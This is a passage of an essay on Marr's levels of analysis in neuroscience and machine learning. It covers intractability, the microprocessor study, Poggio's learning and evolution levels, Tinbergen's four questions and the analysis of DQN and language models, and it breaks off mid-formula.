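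Sometimes scientists have worked out an algorithm before anyone found the hardware. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right one. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that nerve fibres delay the signals from each ear by various amounts, and that certain cells respond most when the two signals arrive together. The cell whose delays cancel the difference in arrival time between the ears indicates the direction of the sound. Experimental evidence for such circuits appeared much later, including Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi's 1988 study of the owl's brainstem. Even Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, counts this as a success for starting with the computation, though he thinks the approach works mainly on easy problems.

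These examples support two claims that people often confuse. Sorting and *Donkey Kong* show that facts at one level do not fix the facts at another. The work on hearing shows that a scientist can sometimes study one level without much evidence from another. The first claim does not imply the second, and in one way counts against it. If many algorithms compute the same function, a scientist who knows only the function cannot tell which one a brain uses. Marr and Poggio had to use evidence from blurred images, eye movements and the sizes of visual filters to choose between their own two algorithms.

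Marr accepted that evidence about one level could bear on another. For instance, the fly computes movement and position separately, which suggested that different nerve cells might perform the two computations. Later data fitted this idea. The two computations seemed to depend on different light receptors, and some mutant fruit flies responded normally to movement but not to position.

### Computations that no procedure can finish

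The best algorithm for a brain depends on the available hardware, as does the choice between the two ways of computing a Fourier transform. Marr and Poggio noted that a digital computer of their time had about three connections per component, whereas the mammalian cortex has between 10 and 10,000. Algorithms that need many simultaneous local operations were therefore inefficient on computers but probably well suited to brains. On this view, hardware limits the choice of algorithm but does not affect the computational theory.

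In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), the psychologist Iris van Rooij argued that the limits apply to the top level too, because a function can describe what a brain does only if the brain could feasibly compute it with limited time and space. *Cognition and Intractability*, by van Rooij, Blokpoel and colleagues, gives the example of choosing pizza toppings. Suppose a theory holds that people pick the combination they would value most. The value of a combination may not follow from the values of its parts, as when someone likes ham with pineapple but neither alone. Ten toppings allow 1,024 combinations, counting the plain pizza, and forty allow about 1.1 trillion. Someone who considered a thousand combinations a second would need about 35 years to consider all those that forty toppings allow. If the values follow no pattern, the person would have to consider every combination, because any one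 left out might be the best.

Many theories in cognitive science describe problems that are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can always solve such a problem in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. One such theory is Dedre Gentner's account of analogy, in which people look for the best match between two structures. Arthur Markman and Gentner concluded that people must therefore use a heuristic, a quick procedure that simplifies the search but may miss the best match.

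van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that this repair does not work. Call the function in the computational theory f and the one that the heuristic computes h. For at least some inputs f and h differ. Given such an input, the computational theory predicts one answer from a person and the algorithm predicts another, so any result that confirms one prediction contradicts the other. The heuristic does not explain how people compute f, because people who use it compute h. The theorist should therefore revise the computational theory.

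If P and NP differ, even a fast heuristic that is almost always right on an NP-hard problem must give wrong answers for infinitely many inputs. If it went wrong on only a finite number, a programmer could list the correct answers for those inputs in a table and have the program check the table before using the heuristic. The result would be a fast algorithm that is always right, and no NP-hard problem has one if P and NP differ.

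The proof is sound, but it implies less about people than it might seem to. A person meets only a finite number of problems in a lifetime, and all the errors might occur on problems too large for anyone to attempt. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that the theory should then specify the smaller range of problems it covers, and researchers should check that people really face only those. They would count narrowing the range as a revision of the computational theory too.

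Their argument has less force when researchers use the ideal solution only as a standard of comparison, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) do in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*. This is reasonable, but anyone who wants an account of what the system itself computes has to make sure that some feasible algorithm could carry out that computation. Cooper and Peebles (2015) similarly think that explanations starting from either the top or the bottom level cannot succeed without close ties to the algorithm.

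### Where the algorithm ends and the hardware begins

The levels also depend on which part of a system one is studying, as the philosopher Ron McClamrock argued in the early 1990s. One example is the 6502, a 1975 microprocessor used in early home computers. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes how its parts are nested. The arithmetic unit contains an adder for eight-digit binary numbers, which contains adders for single binary digits. Each of these consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors.

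A programmer treats "add" as one basic step that the hardware performs. For an engineer designing an eight-digit adder, addition is the task, and it needs its own algorithm, such as adding the lowest digits first and passing the carry along. The gates are the hardware. For an engineer building a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, the gate is the task and the transistors are the hardware. So anyone who claims that an algorithm does not depend on the hardware has to specify which parts count as hardware.

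Marr saw part of this problem in 1976, when he called the distinction between algorithms and mechanisms "rather subtle". He pointed out that computer engineers get from a description of a computation to a pattern of electric current through a programming language, a compiler, an assembler and a basic set of instructions. He expected neuroscientists to develop a similar vocabulary for the brain. They may find it harder, because the parts of a brain might not fit inside one another as neatly. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, a 2026 paper on how brains store memories, argues that brain circuits and networks overlap and affect one another across several scales.

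In some devices the algorithm and the hardware are hard to tell apart. On a slide rule, for instance, the user adds logarithms by moving one piece of wood along another. The philosopher Corey Maley has argued that in analogue computing of this kind the two lower levels are one. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon making a related point about brains. Many researchers who study neural networks believe that the pattern of connections is the computation, and he said that anyone who believes this cannot think about the biology and the computation separately.

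Artificial neural networks are a less clear case. Ku and colleagues put a language model's units and weights at the implementation level, alongside the neurons and circuits of a brain. But the weights are numbers in a file. Engineers can copy the file to another kind of chip and get almost exactly the same outputs from the network, so a chip designer would see the weights as part of the program. When a synapse in a brain grows stronger, the physical tissue changes and so does the procedure it carries out. Software and hardware are therefore easier to separate in an artificial network than in a brain. Within an artificial network, it is harder to separate the weights from the algorithm than the software from the hardware, because nobody wrote the algorithm down separately.

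### The debate between Lengyel and Pillow

In 2024 the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated in *The Journal of Physiology* whether Marr's levels are a useful framework for their field. The exchange grew out of a live debate at the University of Cambridge. According to the University of Basel's *Blueprints of the Mind*, Lengyel defends a pluralistic approach that extends Marr's idea to present-day computational neuroscience. Pillow taught the levels for years before turning against them. He does not want to abandon them altogether but thinks his colleagues are too enthusiastic about them.

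Pillow's main complaint is that Marr favoured the computational level and wanted researchers to start there, which Pillow thinks was bad advice for hard problems. In object recognition, for example, it is difficult even to state the task exactly. Marr's own approach to vision relied on zero-crossings and the 2½-D sketch, which Pillow calls dead ends, and methods that learn from large datasets have overtaken it. Neuroscientists have also made important discoveries that no theory of a task had predicted. Examples are grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, and replay, in which cells in the hippocampus repeat earlier sequences of activity.

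These discoveries are good evidence about where to start looking but weaker evidence about what a complete explanation needs, since researchers who find replay in their recordings still want to know what it is for. "Dead end" may also be too strong for the 2½-D sketch. Poggio (2021), in *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence*, cites MarrNet, a neural network that reconstructs three-dimensional shapes by way of 2½-D sketches. But MarrNet learns from examples, so it supports Marr's choice of representation more than his method.

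Pillow also thinks the levels are a poor way to classify research. Some researchers place recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back into one another, at the computational level, but he thinks one could argue for any of the three. He adds that others have proposed schemes with anywhere from two to seven levels. This objection counts against using the levels to label whole research programmes, but it matters less for using them to ask questions about one system, because one can ask what a recurrent network computes, by what steps, and on what machine without assigning the network to a level.

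In the 2021 essay, a preface to a Chinese translation of *Vision*, Poggio wrote that he does not believe the framework strictly applies to the brain. He still thinks scientists should study a brain at several levels, but he objects to treating explanations at different levels as largely separate, an approach he says Marr emphasised in the book. A software engineer can ignore most details of the hardware, but Reichardt and Poggio had argued in their work on the fly that researchers need to study a nervous system at all levels at the same time. Poggio also wrote that theory without close contact with experiments is "very likely to be sterile".

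Poggio's example is artificial networks trained to recognise images. Activity in some of these networks fits recordings from visual cortex fairly well, but Poggio thinks this does not yet explain the cortex, partly because the usual training method almost certainly differs from how brains learn. He wants models that make testable predictions about the actual circuits. Marr also saw the need for biology, and wrote in 1975 that a theory of neural networks was worthless unless it had close ties to the known anatomy of some part of the brain. He and Poggio disagreed mainly about how soon to bring biology in.

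### A microprocessor studied like a brain

Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would reveal how a system works if researchers had complete data about its hardware. They chose the 6502 because engineers already understand it at every level. Another team had removed the casing from a nearly identical chip, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped all 3,510 transistors and the connections between them. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this map. It could run three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and it recorded the state of every transistor and wire, about 1.5 gigabytes for each second. They treated the games as the chip's behaviour, but studied only how the games started up because the simulation was too slow for anyone to play them.

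Engineers explain the chip as a repeating cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on the parts the instruction needs, such as the adder. It stores the result and fetches the next instruction. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their analyses would lead to this explanation.

They began by disabling the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to a brain. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Losing any one of the rest stopped only one or two of the games. These transistors do general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, and one game happened to need them during start-up when another did not. A researcher who did not know the chip might mistake some of them for "Donkey Kong transistors".

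The other analyses were similarly misleading or incomplete. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the ones the researchers examined had no direct role in setting that brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. The researchers also used Granger causality, a statistical method that tests whether the past of one signal helps predict another. They correctly found that the chip's registers, which are small stores for numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But for *Pitfall* they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

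The most successful method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time. Some matched the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. Both signals are part of how the chip works, but neither reveals its instruction cycle.

The results support Marr's view that recordings from parts are not enough, even when they are complete. But they do not show that an explanation can leave out the parts, since the engineers' account connects the games to instructions, the instructions to circuits and the circuits to transistors. Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors might have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also suggested that someone who understood binary encoding and could control the inputs to one part of the chip might be able to find an adder.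 That researcher would need to start with an idea of the representation and the task.

Some neuroscientists rejected the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski called it "provocative, but misleading". A small team designed the 6502 to exact specifications, whereas brains evolved over millions of years. Brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail, and they do not always respond to the same situation in the same way. Their connections also change whenever they learn something, so Sejnowski thinks that brains, unlike computers, do not have separate software and hardware. He sees no reason why methods for studying one should work on the other.

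Jonas and Kording accept that one should be careful about generalising from chips to brains, but they point out that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has only one type of transistor, its behaviour involves no chance, and researchers can manipulate every part of it. This is a good answer to the objection that brains are more complicated.

It does not fully answer Sejnowski's point about software. Engineers design a processor so that the same circuits can run any program, so no transistor should be specific to *Donkey Kong*, and tests that look for one are bound to mislead. Parts of a brain may be more specialised, and damage to them may reveal more about what they do. In the fly, for instance, damage to a single motion-sensitive cell can have marked effects on behaviour. The failure of the damage tests is therefore weak evidence about brains. The misleading signals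 are stronger evidence, because a part of any complex system can vary with something it has no role in controlling.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) extends the comparison to language models such as GPT-3, a 2020 model with about 175 billion weights. The designers of the 6502 chip, a smaller system, chose its instructions and circuits, so Jonas and Kording could check each analysis against a known answer. Researchers have no such answer for the procedures GPT-3 learned in training.

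## Learning as an added level

The engineers who design a microprocessor decide what it will compute, whereas a brain or an artificial network acquires many of its computations from experience. In 2012 Poggio wrote that Marr's book on vision contained a surprising omission, because it did not explain how an individual, or a whole species, comes to have the computations that Marr described. He proposed a longer list of levels, which runs from top to bottom:

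1. evolution
2. learning and development
3. computation
4. algorithms
5. wetware, hardware, circuits and components

Marr and Poggio had both been interested in learning. Marr's first theories, of the cerebellum, hippocampus and neocortex, were about memory. In the podcast interview *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (Brain Inspired, 2026), Poggio recalled putting off work on learning for about ten years because it seemed more daunting than problems such as seeing in depth. He added learning as a level much later, when he was "looking back".

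### Poggio's argument

Marr and Poggio had explained stereo vision by two facts about surfaces that the brain relies on. Their theory did not explain how a child learns to use these facts, or how the child's ancestors evolved to use them. Poggio therefore thought that the levels left out part of what scientists want to know about intelligence.

He also suggested, more tentatively, that describing the learning algorithms and their prior assumptions might be deeper and more useful than describing what a system has learned. The same learning algorithm can produce a face recogniser from one set of examples and a spoken-word recogniser from another, so an account of the algorithm covers both. It also helps to predict what the system would have learned from different examples. But predicting how the face recogniser will respond to a particular photograph requires knowing what it learned from its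 actual examples.

Poggio's remaining premise came from engineering, where people can build a machine that learns a skill without knowing how the machine performs it. In the late 1990s he rode in an experimental Mercedes that drove itself through central Stuttgart. The pedestrian detector his group had trained for it made about three errors every ten seconds. By 2012 he could cite vision for cars as a practical success of machine learning. The chess computer Deep Blue, another of his examples, was a poor one because it relied mostly on fast search and on rules its makers had worked out for judging positions.

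Poggio argued that full understanding requires every level. He disagreed with some researchers who went further and considered an explanation at the level of learning adequate by itself. By the same argument, he pointed out, someone who knew how to evolve learning machines would not need to understand how they learn. Parents produce children who can see, but this does not make them experts on vision. In Poggio's view, a theory of vision should make predictions about computations, algorithms and biophysics, describe how circuits learn from visual experience, and ideally suggest how evolution could have produced those circuits.

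### What an explanation of learning contains

Poggio had a particular theory in mind. Statistical learning theory studies when a rule learned from examples will also hold for new cases, and its key method is regularisation, which Poggio and Smale (2003), in *The Mathematics of Learning*, explained for mathematicians. Suppose the learner has m examples, each with an input xᵢ and a correct output yᵢ. It chooses the function f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

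(1/m) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + γ‖f‖²

The sum runs over all the examples, so the first part is the average squared error. The second part is a penalty for complexity, where ‖f‖² measures how complex the function is and the positive number γ sets the strength of the penalty. The measure of complexity depends on the kind of function the learner may choose. If f multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, ‖f‖² can be the sum of the squared weights.

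A program that learns the prices of fruit shows what the penalty does. Its only example is a bill of $2 for one apple and one pear. The function is f = w₁a + w₂p, where a and p are the numbers of apples and pears, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are their prices. Without a penalty, any two prices that add up to $2 fit the bill, even $5 for an apple and −$3 for a pear. With γ = 0.1 and a penalty of γ(w₁² + w₂²), there is a single best answer, about $0.95 for each fruit. The prices add up to slightly less than $2 because the penalty pulls both weights towards zero. If γ were 2, each price would fall to $0.50, and the program would predict a bill of $1 instead of $2.

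If the pear's weight counts four times as much, the penalty becomes γ(w₁² + 4w₂²). With γ again at 0.1, the program learns a price of about $1.48 for an apple and $0.37 for a pear. It had the same bill and could choose from the same functions, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty. The bill alone therefore cannot explain why the program gives apples a higher price than pears.

The penalty plays the same role as the continuity constraint in stereo vision, which favoured one of several matches that fitted the images equally well. Poggio, Vincent Torre and Christof Koch had applied regularisation to problems of vision in 1985. Poggio and Smale also described the penalty in terms of probability, which gives a precise meaning to a learner's "prior assumptions". Using the penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing any examples, that the probability of a function f is proportional to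 e^(−‖f‖²), so functions with a large ‖f‖² are improbable.

Most tasks need functions more flexible than weighted sums. A common version of the method builds f out of smooth bumps, one for each example:

f(x) = Σ cᵢK(xᵢ, x), where K(xᵢ, x) = e^(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²)

K is 1 when the new input x is the same as the example xᵢ, and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. cᵢ sets the height of each bump and σ sets the width. If the bumps are extremely narrow, f becomes a look-up table that gives the right output for the examples and 0 for everything else. Wider bumps let an example affect the output for similar inputs, so the learner can handle inputs that were not among the examples.

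The theory must also explain when such answers will be right. Poggio and Smale divided the expected error into two parts. The approximation error is the gap between the true function and the best function available to the learner, and the sample error is the additional error from having a limited number of examples. Allowing more complex functions usually reduces the approximation error but increases the sample error, so the best level of complexity depends on the amount of data.

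The number of examples a learner needs is its sample complexity. Poggio, in *The Learning Problem and Regularization*, a set of lecture slides, derived a formula for cases in which a standard kind of bound holds:

n = C²τ²/ε²

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the error on the examples and the expected error on new cases. The actual gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − e^(−τ²). C is a constant that depends on the problem. Halving ε requires four times as many examples.

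### Why the visual system has many layers

This theory did not explain why the visual cortex is strongly hierarchical. The algorithms that Poggio and Smale described correspond to networks with a single layer, and nothing in the mathematics favoured more layers. Yet layered systems also did better on some engineering tasks. For instance, a program that combined separate detectors for parts of the face, such as eyes and noses, outperformed one trained on whole faces. Children also learn to recognise an object from only a few examples, whereas the algorithms needed a few thousand labelled images.

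Poggio's tentative answer in 2012 was that a hierarchy reduces sample complexity by removing the effects of viewpoint. He estimated how many distinguishable images a single object can produce in a visual field about 10 degrees across:

- more than 10³ from moving it horizontally and vertically
- more than 10³ from rotating it in depth
- more than 10 from rotating it in the plane of the image
- more than 10 from changing its size

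Multiplying these gives at least 10⁸ images. Poggio doubted that people could distinguish more than 100 to 1,000 types of dog, so viewpoint causes far more of the variety among images than differences within a category do. Poggio proposed that an infant's visual system learns how images change by watching things move, since an object that moves smoothly remains the same object. Later stages can then use a "signature" that stays the same from any viewpoint. With this signature, a learner that compares new faces with stored ones might need only one example of a face instead of about 10⁸.

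The estimate shows what the level of learning can add to a computational theory, because it gives a reason for the structure of the visual cortex based on how people learn to recognise things. But 10⁸ exaggerates the difficulty. Neighbouring views of a face look almost the same, and a learner with wide enough bumps would not need to see each one. Poggio's mathematical result about signatures also covers only transformations of a flat image, such as shifting, stretching and turning it in its own plane. It does not cover the turning of a head in depth, which hides one ear and reveals the other, and which contributes a factor of 1,000 to the total.

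### Poggio changes his mind about deep networks

Although he favoured hierarchies, Poggio wrote in the same paper that deep learning networks were "likely to be just a distraction". He cited Marr's 1975 objection that theories of neural networks did not specify what functions the networks should compute and why. Later in 2012, a deep network won the main competition for recognising objects in photographs by a wide margin.

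In the Brain Inspired interview, Poggio said he had been wrong to be sceptical about neural networks. He had used shallow networks because, until about 2008 or 2010, they worked as well as deep ones. In his hierarchical models of vision, only the last layer did any serious learning. He did not believe that a brain could use backpropagation, the method that calculates how the weights in every layer affect the error. He still thinks he was right about the brain, but says he was wrong not to use the method in machines.

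Poggio now has a different answer to the puzzle about layers. In *Position* (2025), he and three colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from simpler functions that each depend on only a small, fixed number of variables. The number of simpler functions must grow no faster than some fixed power of d.

Some functions of eight variables consist of seven functions of two variables each. Four combine the variables in pairs, two combine the four results in pairs, and one combines the last two results. If every variable and every intermediate result can take ten values, seven tables with 100 entries each, or 700 entries in all, are enough to specify such a function. A single table for all eight variables would need 10⁸ entries. Poggio said that for a picture of about a thousand pixels, a function without helpful structure could require as many as 10¹⁰⁰⁰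 parameters.

*Position* proves that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. A computer can carry out such a function with a network of logic gates that each have only a few inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of d. A deep network can mirror this structure, which is a general reason to use many layers.

The theorem explains less about learning than about layers, because it applies to every efficiently computable function, including ciphers that cryptographers design so that nobody can work out the rule from examples. Poggio acknowledges that learning each piece of a function would be easy with examples of its inputs and outputs, but that training on the whole function may be hard. He thinks language models partly avoid this problem because they learn to predict each next word, and so receive feedback at many small steps.

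Poggio and Gabrieli (2026), in *The Missing Foundations of Intelligence*, propose a second principle, genericity, to explain why gradient descent succeeds. They conjecture that the functions we want machines to learn have strong simple components, such as a roughly linear trend, which guide the early steps of training. They also compare today's artificial intelligence to the study of electricity between Alessandro Volta's battery in 1800 and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism in 1864. People can build useful machines but do not know why they work so well.

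This comparison complicates Poggio's 2012 argument. He described statistical learning theory as remarkably complete, so an engineer who could train a machine might also have claimed to understand learning. But the deep networks that have since become dominant are largely outside that theory. An engineer can therefore reproduce a skill and still lack an explanation at the level of learning, which is the level Poggio added.

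### Evolution at the top

Poggio put evolution above learning because he doubted that superior learning algorithms alone could explain how well animals learn. Animals also start with much knowledge about the world. In the fruit-price example, a programmer chose the penalty before the program received the bill, while many of the corresponding constraints in animals came from natural selection. Poggio considered this in the spirit of Marr's work, with evolution as the source of the constraints that make vision possible.

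In 2012 he asked whether the ability to learn might have evolved from reflexes and simple memories. Poggio (2026), in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*, suggested a possible path:

1. A single connection between nerve cells links a stimulus to a movement, such as a touch to a withdrawal.
2. The strength of the connection begins to change with experience. Eric Kandel and Ladislav Tauc published evidence of such changes in the sea slug *Aplysia* in 1965.
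3. Connections from later stages back to earlier ones allow the animal to refine its responses.
4. Forward and backward pathways, wired at random to begin with, organise themselves into circuits that can learn across several stages.
5. The hippocampus stores particular episodes and passes them repeatedly to the cortex, which gradually takes over the stable associations.
6. Many such memories, stacked together, support planning, abstraction and language.

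The fourth step sounds the least likely, and Poggio supports it with a 2025 model by Liao and colleagues. Their circuit has a repeated pattern of four connections between forward and backward pathways, and each connection changes only in response to nearby activity. Starting from random wiring, the circuit comes to perform a form of gradient descent. This makes it more plausible that evolution could have found a multi-layer learning method without specifying all the wiring in the genes. But a working model cannot show that any animal's brain evolved this way, and Poggio calls the account speculative.

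### Two columns instead of five rows

Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end of the 2012 paper. Keith Nishihara, who had worked with Marr on recognising shapes, pointed out that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own. He suggested placing it beside vision rather than above it:

| | Vision | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | theory of stereo vision or shape recognition | mathematics of learning |
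| Algorithm | for example, matching the output of several filters | particular learning algorithms |
| Mechanism | for example, filtering and correlation in the cortex | learning mechanisms in the cortex |

Regularisation fits the right-hand column well. The formula specifies what the learner computes, and the analysis of errors explains why that function should work on new cases. The formula does not specify a procedure. One can find the fruit prices by solving an equation. When both weights count equally, f has the form c(a + p), and c must satisfy (γ + 2)c = 2, so c ≈ 0.95. Gradient descent would reach the same prices through many small adjustments. Either procedure could run on different kinds of hardware.

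Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, also treats learning this way. He asks what problems today's learning systems solve and what general form their learning takes, and sets aside whether brains contain similar networks. He explicitly places this inquiry at Marr's computational level. He concludes that much of modern artificial intelligence depends on supervised learning, in which a system makes a guess and changes in response to a correct answer. A scheme that puts all of learning on a single level above computation has no obvious way to distinguish this claim from a claim about synapses.

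Nishihara's table also avoids a problem with Poggio's list, which orders its levels by two different relations. In the lower part, as in Marr's scheme, the hardware carries out the algorithm and the algorithm carries out the computation. The upper levels instead produce what is below them, since learning produces the computation and evolution produced the ability to learn.

Separate columns fail to connect learning to what it produces. An account of how a child learns to see has to explain how the changes described in the right column lead to the visual system described in the left. In a brain, learning and seeing also depend on many of the same synapses, whereas an artificial network usually finishes training before people use it.

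Poggio accepted that rival arrangements might be logically better than his, and said that any complete list of levels would be arbitrary. He mainly wanted to record a change in what scientists count as understanding. Biologists were once satisfied to identify the gene responsible for a disease, but they now want to know how it works within a network of chemical reactions. He thought machine learning had changed expectations about intelligence in a similar way. This change is a good reason to study learning, but it does not favour a fifth row over a second column. Poggio has not always used the longer list, and in his 2021 preface to *Vision* he named only hardware, algorithms and computations as examples of levels.

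### Whether learning and evolution are levels at all

The other objection came from Joel Leibo, then a doctoral student with Poggio. Leibo asked whether evolution wasn't just a particular learning algorithm. If learning and evolution differ only in their algorithms, the difference belongs to Marr's algorithmic level, and neither needs a level of its own. Leibo also could not see how anyone could completely describe a complex system at the "learning" or "evolution" level, and thought that adding these levels would radically change what "level" meant.

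Learning and evolution may differ in what they achieve as well as in how they achieve it. Learning changes an individual during its lifetime, while natural selection changes a population over generations, partly by favouring individuals that learn well. Because selection depends on survival and reproduction, it does not necessarily favour the solution that a learner reaches by minimising its errors in recognising faces. For example, a fast recogniser that makes more mistakes might leave more offspring than a slower, more accurate one.

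Leibo's point about complete description is harder to answer. Suppose a programmer types the price $0.95 for each fruit into a second program that adds up bills in the same way as the first. The two programs now compute the same bills by the same algorithm, and they can run on identical machines. Everything Marr wanted to know about how they work now is the same for both, but only the first learned its prices. Its history explains why it has these prices but does not describe how it works now, so learning is not a level in Marr's sense.

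Leibo's stricter usage keeps that meaning clear, but it leaves the framework unable to explain where a system's abilities come from. This is acceptable for a pocket calculator, whose circuits don't change after manufacture, but less so for a child learning to recognise faces, because psychologists also want to explain how the child acquired the skill.

### Tinbergen's four questions

Biologists have another way to separate these matters. As Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, recounts, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about an animal's behaviour in 1963. Two concern how an individual works and develops, and two concern evolution. The fly that chases other flies can illustrate them, along with the nearest entries in Poggio's list:

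| Tinbergen's question | Applied to a male fly chasing another fly | Nearest entry in Poggio's list |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | How do its eyes, nerve cells and muscles steer it? | Algorithms and hardware |
| Ontogeny | How does this ability develop in the individual fly? | Learning and development |
| Adaptive significance | How does chasing help the fly survive or reproduce? | Computation, in part |
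| Phylogeny | From what earlier behaviour did chasing evolve? | Evolution |

The match for computation is only partial. Marr's "why" concerns whether a function suits its task, as when the continuity constraint leads to correct depths. Tinbergen would also have asked why seeing depth correctly helps an animal to survive. Evolution appears twice in Tinbergen's scheme, once for what a trait does for an animal today and once for how its ancestors came to have it. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, a 2021 paper, points out that a behaviour's original function may differ from its current one. Poggio's single entry for evolution does not make this distinction.

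According to *Through Time and Across Traits*, a 2026 paper on human evolution, Tinbergen thought that a complete explanation needs answers to all four of his questions, and that many apparent disagreements disappear once people notice that they are answering different ones. This resolves some of the dispute about learning. If a theory of learning explains how a skill develops and a computational theory explains what it achieves, neither is a deeper version of the other. The answers can still be evidence for one another. For example, how a skill develops may suggest how it evolved.

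*The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) uses Tinbergen's four questions to keep the focus on human language. Whether a computer could learn something like language, given unlimited data and computing power, is a different question from how children learn it. A successful language model shows one way the skill can be learned, but only evidence about children can show whether they learn it that way.

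Tinbergen's questions are too coarse to capture some of Marr's distinctions. The fly's rule for detecting motion and the cells that carry it out both belong under "mechanism", although a physiologist could know a great deal about the cells without having found the rule. Biologists can restore the distinction by asking Marr's questions within each of Tinbergen's. Under mechanism, they would ask what the fly's motion detector computes, by what algorithm and with which cells. Under ontogeny, they would ask the same questions about any process by which experience changes the detector.

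## The training process and the trained network are different things to explain

Nishihara's table has separate columns for learning and the skill it produces. For a trained artificial network, one can ask Marr's questions about the program that adjusted the weights or about the network it produced, and the answers will differ.

### The levels applied to a game player

DQN (deep Q-network) is DeepMind's program that learns to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward that depends on how well they turn out. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) uses DQN to show how Marr's levels could clear up arguments in machine learning.

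At the computational level, Hamrick and Mohamed gave DQN the goal of choosing actions that maximise reward, given what it observes. The Bellman equation expresses this goal:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Q(s, a) is the total reward a player can expect after taking action a in situation s and choosing the best action every time after that. The immediate reward is r, the next situation is s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. E is the average over chance outcomes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A player who knew Q for every situation would only have to pick the action with the highest value.

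The algorithm is Q-learning, which starts from guesses about Q and corrects them after each move. In the game Breakout, for example, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose the current estimate for moving left is 4. The player moves left, a brick breaks for 1 point, and the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the updated target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so Q-learning moves the estimate part of the way from 4 towards 5.5. An alternative called SARSA uses the value of the action the player actually takes next, even if it is a poor one. If that action is worth only 3, SARSA moves the estimate towards 3.7. Hamrick and Mohamed count both as ways of solving the Bellman equation.

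They place the architecture of the network that estimates Q at the implementation level, along with the optimiser, which uses the slopes of the error to adjust the network's weights. They also put two training aids there. A replay buffer stores past moves so that the program can train on them again, and a target network, an older copy of the main one, supplies the values on the right-hand side of the equation. Their lowest level therefore includes software, whereas Marr's was physical hardware.

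Hamrick and Mohamed then took up a complaint by the psychologist Gary Marcus that DQN does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. At the computational level, one can reply that nobody gave DQN the goal of discovering objects, and that anyone who wants it to do so should build that into the goal. At the implementation level, the complaint may be that this kind of network is badly suited to representing separate objects. There is also the factual question of whether a particular network trained on Breakout has come to represent the paddle and the ball. It might have done so even though nobody made that a goal, and the only way to find out is to study the trained network.

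Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, made a general version of this objection. Analyses like the one of DQN apply Marr's levels to the learning process, and don't explain what the network represents or what algorithm it has learned. Q-learning stops when training ends, but the trained network still turns each screen into a set of values, using a procedure that no one wrote and the analysis does not describe.

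Davies and Khakzar added that, without some method of interpretation, the levels apply to a trained network only in a trivial way. The lists of numbers in its layers are the representations, and the forward pass, the series of multiplications and additions that leads from input to output, is the algorithm. This description is equally true of every network with the same architecture. DeepMind used one architecture for 49 Atari games, so the description cannot explain why one set of weights plays Breakout and another plays Pong.

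Hamrick and Mohamed came closer to explaining the trained network when they treated DQN's visual part as a system with its own levels. Its goal is to turn an image into a compact description that stays the same when things shift position, and its algorithm is convolution, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image. This analysis explains what such a network can easily learn, but not which filters it learned. They wanted to help researchers argue about methods, and a researcher choosing between Q-learning and SARSA needs an account of the learning. Davies and Khakzar accepted that such analyses are useful for examining design decisions.

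### Is the training objective what a language model computes?

The training objective is part of the training process, but it might also explain the trained network. In the revised version of their paper, Ku and colleagues place a language model's training objective at the computational level, together with the model's departures from ideal standards such as the laws of probability. They point out that much about these systems is hard to interpret, but that people understand the objective well because they write it down explicitly. Researchers can start from the objective and reason towards behaviour they understand less well.

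A network's training objective and its computation are different kinds of thing. Equating them is most plausible for a model trained only on next-word prediction, because its output is exactly what the objective scores. But even such a network, halfway through training, has the same objective as the finished one and gives different probabilities for the same text, so it computes a different function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes the related complaint that engineers train these models to predict tokens, but users rely on them for jokes and advice and would not be satisfied with just any next token.

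Ku and colleagues' best evidence comes from work that some of them had done earlier. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked what one could predict about a language model from the problem it was trained to solve. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-word prediction.) They reasoned with Bayes' rule. Given an input, the model has to find the most probable output, and

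P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

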